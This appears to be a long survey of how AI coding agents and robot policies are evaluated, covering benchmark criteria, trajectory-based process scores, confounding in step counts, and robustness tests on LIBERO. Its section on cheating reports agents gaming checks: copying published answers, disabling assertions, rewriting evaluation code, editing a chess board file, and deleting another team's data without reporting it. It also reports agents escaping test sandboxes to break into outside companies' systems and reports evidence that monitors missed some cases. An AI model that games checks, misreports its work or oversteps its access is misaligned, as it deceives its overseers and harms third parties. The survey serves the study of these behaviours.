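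Agents that score similarly under one standard can differ more under a stricter one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) has larger tasks and more blocking criteria than version 1.1.

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
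| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition has a commercial interest in these rankings, although the new version moved its own model down from third place to sixth among the eight models listed.

The criteria still depend on the taste of the people who wrote them. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function could send the two parts to different places. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might well have merged the patch. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

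Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong patches passing and in another as fewer errors of both kinds, wrong patches passing and correct ones failing. Outsiders can't easily tell which description is right, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A company could publish most of that without releasing the tasks, but a full list of hidden requirements would reveal much of what FrontierCode tests.

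## What the step-by-step records of coding agents show

A maintainer who reviews a patch sees only the finished code. The agent's trajectory also contains the searches, edits and test runs that led to it, and these can differ greatly between patches that pass the same tests. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that fixed the same bug in pytest. One took 10 steps with no failed actions, while the other took 49, with repeated errors and recoveries.

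Several research groups have derived process measures from these records. The tests already show whether an attempt passed, so a process measure is mainly useful if it predicts something else, such as whether the agent would pass again or whether a maintainer would accept the patch.

### How AgentLens scores an attempt

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,614 attempts by eight models at 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the models used OpenHands, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code.

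AgentLens first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done, so reading a file normally counts as exploration but counts as verification if the agent has edited that file. Five software engineers and two language models labelled a sample of 200 actions, and the automatic labels matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

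AgentLens then merges several passing attempts at the same task into a reference graph, leaving out the attempt being scored. Attempts that start with equivalent actions share a path, which branches where they diverge. Only 47 tasks had the five passing attempts this required. Those tasks account for 1,815 attempts, of which 1,136 passed.

The score runs from 0 to 100. Half of it depends equally on how much of the best-matching path the attempt covers and on its coherence:

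coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backward one. A move within a stage counts only towards the total number of moves. An attempt with six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves within a stage and four blind retries has a coherence of 0.75 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.5. Another 40 points depend on whether the attempt has the same stages and actions as the reference, in a similar order. Every attempt that passes the tests gets the last 10 points.

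A pass is "ideal" at 70 points or more, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. Of the passes, 229 were ideal (20.2%), 785 were solid (69.1%) and 122 were lucky (10.7%).

The cutoff of 47 comes from a separate set of 278 attempts, where roughly that value on a related score best separated passes from failures. A lucky pass is therefore one whose process looks more like that of a typical failure. That alone doesn't make the patch worse or mean that the agent would fail if it tried again.

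### Five kinds of lucky pass

Sahoo and colleagues sorted the lucky passes automatically into five kinds.

| Kind | Passes | Average actions | Average tokens | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 857,000 | Retried or went in circles until something worked |
| Incomplete | 41 | 12.1 | 162,000 | Apparently made only part of the fix |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 34,000 | Made a quick edit and never checked it |
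| Different but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 233,000 | Solved the problem in a way the reference lacks |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 1,377,000 | Kept searching without focus |

All five cases of excessive exploration came from GPT-4.1. In one, it made a one-line fix to the web framework Django at step 6, and the tests passed at step 43. It then reread directories for 57 more steps. The whole run used 2.6 million tokens.

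The "incomplete" label is less well supported. Sahoo and colleagues infer that these patches are partial, and that the tests were too weak to detect this, because the attempts cover only 17% of the reference on average, but nobody reviewed the patches. In the case they describe in detail, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce a bug in the Python library requests but never edited the library. If that attempt really passed, either the log is missing an edit or the benchmark's tests can pass on the original code. The same task produced 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

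Redundant steps occurred in 57% of ideal passes but only 25% of lucky ones, and loops in which the agent went back over earlier work were also more common in ideal passes. Counting these signs of waste would therefore not have identified the lucky passes. Sahoo and colleagues explain that ideal attempts tend to be longer and more thorough, which leaves more room for waste. Lucky passes stood out in how many steps each burst of blind retries took, 11.4 compared with 2.7 in ideal passes.

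### How the ranking of models changes

| Model | Success rate | Average score of passes | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
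| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o has the lowest success rate but the third-highest score, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks third by success rate and sixth by score. The two leading models also swap places, though only 1.2 points separate them. The order by score stayed the same on the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o's high rank is not just a result of passing only easy tasks, where a tidy process is easier.

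Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes, and six of those were on a single scikit-learn task. The model averaged about five attempts per task, so it probably passed this one every time or nearly every time without running a test. Six such passes on one task are unlikely to be luck. The model may have understood the bug or remembered the published fix.

The same data include several attempts per model at each task, so they could be used to test the label properly, by checking whether a model that passes with a low score is more likely to fail its other attempts at that task. Sahoo and colleagues don't report this, and they didn't compare their scores with maintainers' verdicts. They found that the related score ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure 76.6% of the time. Comparing each attempt with the single most similar passing attempt did slightly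 better, at 80.5%. Both figures measure how well the method separates passes from failures, which the tests had already determined.

### Different habits at the same success rate

The largest study of this kind, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), covers 143,209 attempts by 125 combinations of model, tools and settings. The tasks come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent changes to open-source projects.

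Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used the same tools and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. Every pair differed reliably on at least two measures, and 58 of the 60 differed on at least three. To rule out ordinary variation between runs, they split each agent's runs in half and compared the halves. The halves differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time.

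These habits are stable enough to identify an agent. A simple matching procedure used a profile of eight features to pick the right agent out of 111 on a different set of projects. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. The profile left out success, token counts and tool names. The agents had not all attempted the same mix of tasks, which may have made the matching easier. Across five programming languages, where 16 agents did attempt the same tasks, the procedure was right 90.3% of the time.

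Two agents with equal success rates may have solved different tasks, which could explain some of the differences in workflow. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 with two different prompts. It solved 359 of 500 tasks with each prompt, including 27 that it failed with the other. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore also looked at three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in five out of five runs. On one of them, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6.

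None of this shows which workflow is better. Badertdinov and Golubev don't compare workflows with the quality of the patches, and they leave the relationship between workflows and cost or speed to future work.

### Why failures look longer

The number of steps is the easiest process measure to compute, and a high number seems to be a sign of failure. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that failed attempts by three agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones. They suggested that stopping long attempts early could save computation.

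In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts, using 9,374 attempts by 19 agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failures were longer than its successes, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared attempts at the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents had solved and others had not, the successes were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failures.

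An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. A careful agent and a quick agent each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Each agent takes a fixed number of steps at each level of difficulty, whether it passes or fails.

| | Steps per attempt | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, easy tasks | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Quick agent, easy tasks | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Careful agent, hard tasks | 80 | 40 | 60 |
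| Quick agent, hard tasks | 60 | 10 | 90 |

The averages come out as follows:

| | Average steps in passes | Average steps in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 32 | 24 |
| Hard tasks | 76 | 68 |
| **All tasks** | **43** | **57** |

In this example, the length of an attempt has no effect on its outcome. Failures are longer over all tasks because three quarters of them are on hard tasks, which take more steps. Failures are also longer for each agent separately (74 steps against 52 for passes with the careful agent, and 48 against 26 with the quick one). At each level of difficulty, passes are longer because most of them come from the careful agent, which takes more steps.

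Mehtiyev and Assunção's second comparison removes the effect of task difficulty but brings in differences between agents, so it doesn't show that longer attempts help. Comparing an agent's passes with its own failures at the same task would avoid both problems, but they had only one attempt per agent at each task.

Task difficulty distorts other warning signs too. Shu and colleagues define a search loop as ten or more searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test run. On SWE-bench Verified, these loops occurred in 56% of failures and 41% of successes. They also occurred in 68% of attempts at hard tasks but only 34% of attempts at easy ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção, however, found that agents that read for longer before their first edit tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.68). Reading for ten steps before the first edit could therefore count against an agent on one measure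 and in its favour on the other.

Search loops were still the most stable of the eight main signs that Shu and colleagues tested, since they were also associated with failure on SWE-Bench Pro. Five of the eight signs were associated with failure on one benchmark and success on the other, although for one of those five the link was negligible on the first benchmark.

### Whether checking more leads to success

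Among the 19 agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that spent a larger share of their steps on checking tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50. That share ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%. With so few agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8, and many of the agents share a model or a set of tools, so they are not fully independent. The agent that checked least, which ran on Doubao-Seed-Code, solved 78% of the tasks.

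Even a well-established correlation would not show that checking causes success. Newer models may both write better code and run more tests, so making an old model run more tests might not help much. The correlation can also reverse within a single model. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their own tests an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved, presumably because hard tasks need more testing.

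Chen and colleagues also came closest to running an experiment. They asked two models that could have tested more to write new test files, and they told two others, which already wrote such files on most tasks, not to write any.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
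| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The prompts changed how often the models wrote tests. GPT-5.2 had written test files on only 2.4% of tasks and started doing so on another 93.2%, but it solved the same number of tasks as before. None of the four differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. However, both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer tasks, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Each task was run only once with each prompt, and some software versions differed between the runs.

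The experiment also concerns only new test files, so all four models could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly. Other kinds of checking can change even when the amount of testing barely does. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest and highest effort settings, the number of test runs hardly rose, but the share of attempts in which the model reviewed its own changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

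These studies also don't examine whether checking makes a patch more acceptable to a maintainer. It might, even if the success rate stays the same, because an agent that tests unusual inputs could fix faults that the benchmark's tests miss.

### Finding the right place in the code

Another possible process measure is whether the agent found the code that needed fixing. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared agents' patches with the original developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent, 92% to 96% of the patches that passed changed every file that the developer changed, but only 28% to 32% changed all the same functions, and 5% to 8% changed exactly the same lines. Among the patches that failed, 59% to 67% also changed every file that the developer changed. They conclude that locating the fault exactly is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

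Where a patch makes its edits is still somewhat related to whether it passes. Only 14% to 16% of failed patches edited all the right functions, about half the share among passing patches. But a grader that required this would reject roughly 70% of the patches that pass.

Mehtiyev and Assunção give examples of agents that found the right file and still failed. They picked out 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents had solved, although the developer's fix changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some screens, and the value doubles again each time a user saves and reloads the figure. The developer's three-line fix restored the original value before saving. The agent changed four files of display code to try to stop matplotlib from doubling the resolution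 at all. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute most of these failures to poor judgement about which part of a program to change. Some of the 12 tasks may also be unfair, since OpenAI found many faulty tests when it audited tasks that its own model had struggled with.

### The case against penalising unusual routes

AgentLens defines a good process partly by what other successful attempts did. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that about 53% of passes are efficient but atypical, meaning they are orderly but overlap little with the reference. The score is designed to accept these passes, and most of them count as solid.

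The scoring can label a valid attempt as a lucky pass. On a task from Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it, and confirmed that the fix worked. The attempt scored 37 and counted as a lucky pass because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues class it among 15 lucky passes that were different but valid, and say that such low scores partly reflect gaps in the reference. Excluding those 15 lowers the lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%.

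The score also depends on which models' attempts are used to build the reference graphs. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without any attempts by the model they were scoring, seven of the eight models lost points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most, 3.8 points. The ranking changed little, but an agent that works unlike any existing model would have nothing similar in the graph. A developer who selected agents by this score would therefore favour those that work like existing ones.

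There is some reason to be suspicious of unusual routes, since they may go with patches that work but are awkward to maintain, but this is a reason to review the patch itself. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a patch to pylint that passed the tests although it searched folders the user had asked to ignore. A maintainer might well have preferred the developer's version, which avoided this and also removed some duplicated code. A review would find the fault in the agent's patch whatever route the agent had taken.

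A company can measure most of the problems with a lucky pass without a reference graph. It can count tokens to see how much money brute force wastes, and it can run the tests itself before accepting an unverified edit. Trial and error is more serious when an action can't be undone, as on a live database, but the company can forbid dangerous actions there. With these safeguards, users don't need to discourage an agent from reaching a correct patch by a new route.

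## Agents that score by finding the answer or altering the check

Agents can pass a check without doing the task. They can find the answer, satisfy the check in some other way, or change the check. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, usually without claiming that the agent meant to deceive anyone. It differs from reaching a correct patch by an unusual route, where the agent has still done the work.

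### Three routes to an unearned pass

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that tests AI models. In 2025 it used a language model to search the logs of its agent tests for cheating, and people then confirmed each successful case. One of the tests, Cybench, consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online write-up to solve a puzzle, and one in which o3 did.

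Agents have found answers on other kinds of benchmark too. Kirgis and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 comparison of agents, in which web-browsing agents went to the website that hosted the benchmark's dataset. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them.

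An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the task. In one SWE-bench Verified task, CAISI gave o4-mini a bug that triggered an assertion, a line that stops a program when something is wrong. The issue suggested removing the duplicate data that caused the problem, but the model disabled the assertion instead. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks with code that clearly would not work as a real fix. It found no such cases for the four other models it examined.

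An agent can raise its score most directly by changing the check. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, the nonprofit that ran the study of maintainers, in which agents rewrote the evaluation code to report success however badly they had done. All five models in CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs edited the test files at least once. None of those edits worked, because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

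Each route needs its own defence. Restoring the tests doesn't stop an agent from reading a published fix. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software, and o3 used it on two tasks to look up the repaired code. Cutting off the internet would have prevented that, but o4-mini could still have disabled the assertion, which only better tests or a reader would catch.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the puzzle, and none of the guesses were right. A wrong guess counts as an ordinary failure, so the success rate doesn't show that the agent tried to skip the work.

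### What a leaked answer does to the score

A log may show that an agent saw the answer, but the agent might have solved the task anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, designed a test called AcquaBench to separate the two possibilities. They used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question under three conditions:

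1. **No planted answer.** The agent can search only the passages that the benchmark provides, and has to work out the answer from them.
2. **Correct answer planted.** Luo and Peng add a sentence to one passage that states the correct answer.
3. **Wrong answer planted.** They add the same sentence to the same passage, but with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. With no planted answer, the model incorrectly named Resnais and two other people. With the correct answer planted, it named Alain Robbe-Grillet. When Luo and Peng planted a wrong name instead, the model gave that name.

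The agents reached the passages through four interfaces, including a search function and messages from another agent, for a total of 540 attempts per model in each condition.

| | No planted answer | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Correct minus none | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
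| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

"Correct minus none" measures how much the score rises when the answer leaks. But the score might rise only because the extra sentence draws the agent's attention to a useful passage. "Correct minus wrong" rules this out, because the added sentences differ only in the answer they give. The gaps of 19.1 to 25.9 points therefore show that the agents' success depended on the planted answer being right.

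These gaps overstate how much a leak inflates a benchmark score, because they also include the drop caused by the wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer raised the score by 18 points and the wrong one lowered it by 8, for a total gap of about 26. The rise from the correct answer alone, which ranges from 11.3 to 18.0 points, is a better measure of the inflation.

A leaked answer can also hide a real difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B when no answer was planted, but 0.6 points lower when the correct answer was planted for both. The 0.6-point gap is small enough to be chance.

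AcquaBench doesn't measure how often agents go looking for answers, because Luo and Peng put the answers where an ordinary search would find them. The agents did nothing improper by using them. The tested models were also small and from 2024, and newer models might check a planted claim against the other passages more carefully.

### Why a marker of exposure stopped working

Most benchmark owners can't rerun every task under three conditions, so they look in the log for signs that an agent saw the answer. Luo and Peng tested one such sign. For each source the agent read, they multiplied the share of the question's words that appear in it by the share of the answer's words that do. They used the highest product as the attempt's score.

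If a question has ten words, a planted source that contains eight of them and the whole answer scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In the experiment above, the marker ranked an attempt that succeeded because of the planted answer above an honest success 92.5% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the model.

Luo and Peng then divided the planted information between two sources. For example, one question asks to whom a film is dedicated. In one source, the film is dedicated to a person identified only by a code, and the other source gives the name behind the code, Sam Phillips. An agent that reads both can work out the answer. But the first source contains the question's words without the answer, so it scores 0.8 × 0 = 0 in the invented example. The second contains the answer and perhaps one of the question's words, so it scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

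When the information was split, the marker ranked the leaked success above the honest one only 37.6% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, both worse than chance. An honest success often involves a passage that mentions both the question's subject and the answer, so it looked more suspicious than a leaked one. Reversing the ranking would help here, but the marker would then fail on answers planted in a single source.

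Luo and Peng made this failure very likely, because they kept only split sources that scored 0.25 or less. The agents still relied on the planted information. On the 36 questions in this version, scores were higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, by 11.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B. An auditor who relied on the marker would have missed this influence. The evidence that the leak inflated scores is weaker for Qwen2.5-32B. Its score was 4.2 points higher than with no planted answer, and the true difference could be zero.

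### How often current agents cheat

Some researchers avoid the detection problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) log which files an agent opens and changes during machine-learning tasks, so they can count tampering with the evaluation separately from peeking at held-out data. Neither method depends on anyone's interpretation of a transcript, but planting loopholes only detects agents that use those particular loopholes.

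The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
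| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large for chance to explain.

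Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report this. The deletion did free up space, so this is closer to the customer service agents' corrupt successes than to a stolen answer. The cheating rate also covers all runs, including failures, so a buyer can't subtract 8 points from Gemini 4 Neon's score on another benchmark to find how often it succeeds without cheating.

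Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes the results for each model and environment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range among models from two companies. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking tasks and counts any attempt to go outside a task's scope or rules as cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI takes this as a sign that the details of training matter as well as ability. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

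### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its agents were involved.

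Nine days later, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents of its own in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude was looking for flags, as in Cybench, and broke into a different organisation's live systems. TechSpot reports that the incidents spanned six runs and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation company had connected it to the internet.

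Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first review used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a batch of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The missed batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

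A grader that only checks whether the agent submitted the right flag can't detect whose computers the agent broke into along the way. Anthropic learned of all four break-ins from transcripts, and of one only seven months after it happened. Torcetrapib similarly looked good on a cholesterol test, which didn't measure the harm the drug caused.

The incidents are weak evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary work, because Anthropic had asked it to break into a system, described the targets as simulated, and switched off the safeguards that come with its released models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the misconfiguration, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases, in a passage quoted in Constellation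 Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. It adds that only the most recent model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting.

In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

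### Whether a win is a win

There is a good case for the view that "a win is a win", though Kirgis and colleagues reject it. Programmers look up existing solutions all the time, and an employer who wants a bug fixed would rather have a copied fix today than an original one next week. Finding a loophole that a benchmark's designers overlooked also takes skill, sometimes more than the task itself. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, a program it can't beat. The model never won fairly. Its only way to do what Palisade asked was to hack the game's environment, which it did in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

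Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in use. Their point also applies to the chess games, because editing the board file doesn't help someone who wants advice on a position.

Whether a shortcut should count as a success depends on what the score is for. It should count if the shortcut will also be available in real use and the user would accept the result. For example, if a newer version of a library already contains the fix, an agent that finds it has saved its user time. When a test is meant to measure how dangerous a model is, shortcuts should also count as evidence of what the model can do. Agents that can break into Hugging Face are capable hackers, whether or not they solved the exercises in ExploitGym, and a laboratory that recorded their shortcuts only as failures would underestimate them.

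The reply is right when the shortcut exists only in the test, such as a published flag or a dataset of answers. It is also right whenever an agent changes the check, because the user still has the bug.

Counting every suspicious pass as a failure can make the success rate too low, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but on 15 of them it looked up an answer that won't exist in real use. Its success rate without those answers is somewhere between 45% and 60%. The tester can rerun the 15 tasks with the answers out of reach. If the agent solves 6 of them, the best estimate is 51%.

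Some evidence also suggests that cheating carries over from one task to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, had agents work on one problem with a shared record of teammates' submissions, then gave them a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty. An agent that cheats on a test may therefore also cheat on real work, even if it has to find a different shortcut.

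But some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would measure "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as only the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In five more games, the model never used the engine, and it lost. Five games is a small sample, but the change from 20 out of 20 to none is too large to dismiss.

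Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That is a fair defence of the first 20 games, but the model's final reports on those games never mentioned the engine. If they had, the person running the test could have decided whether the wins counted.

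## Robot policies that repeat a learned motion

A robot can also pass a test by repeating a motion it learned in training, which works only if every object is roughly where it was then.

Developers usually build a vision-language-action policy by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it to imitate recorded demonstrations, each paired with an instruction. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. In the set-up described in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the policy receives the instruction, the arm's current position and pictures from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. It returns seven numbers that specify how to move and rotate the gripper and whether to open or close it. Researchers mostly use four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and run each task 50 times.

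Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that these test tasks nearly repeat the training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and success rule are the same. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues modified the LIBERO tasks and ran three policies (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) on the new versions. All three pass more than 90% of the original tasks. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces the published scores, and their averages over the four groups of tasks are as follows.

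| | Restyled objects or reworded instruction | Swapped positions | New task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 21% | 1% |

With swapped positions, π0.5 did best on the Goal tasks, where it passed 38% and the other two policies passed none. The standard scores did not show this difference.

The robots' behaviour suggests that they failed because they were repeating a learned motion. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same motion and still picked up the dressing. Zhou and colleagues illustrate these behaviours but don't count how often they occurred.

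They also moved the target object by increasing distances. Success rates collapsed beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal calculated from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so these limits are about 14 cm and 28 cm. In their own runs, π0.5 succeeded in every attempt with the object in its original place, 91 to 92% at 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm, 7 to 11% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. Part of the last drop comes from the benchmark itself. Half the attempts at 35 cm were impossible, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket was no longer on the table.

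A robot that replayed a fixed motion would almost certainly miss an object 7 cm away. So π0.5 adjusts its motion to what the cameras show, but only over a short range.

### A fault in the new-task test

The near-zero scores for new tasks are less trustworthy. LIBERO's software takes the instruction from the task file's name, and LIBERO-PRO changed the files' contents but not their names. A typical test program therefore gives the policy the old instruction but grades it on the new task, so a policy that follows the instruction will fail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *RoboDuo* that the published scores were produced this way and are near zero "by construction".

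Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each published entry used, but they cite a re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 passed 4% of the new tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the right one. Wang and colleagues also gave π0.5 the right instruction, and it averaged 30% on new tasks. Their copy of π0.5 also did better than the published one when positions were swapped (34% against 21%). The instruction doesn't change in that test, so the wrong instruction can't account for the whole difference between their results and the published ones. Even with the right instruction, π0.5 fails most new tasks in familiar scenes.

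### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied LIBERO in seven ways and tested ten policies. Three had similar scores on the standard test, but each failed under different changes.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard test** | **97.1%** | **95.2%** | **94.2%** |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 50.3% | 6.6% |
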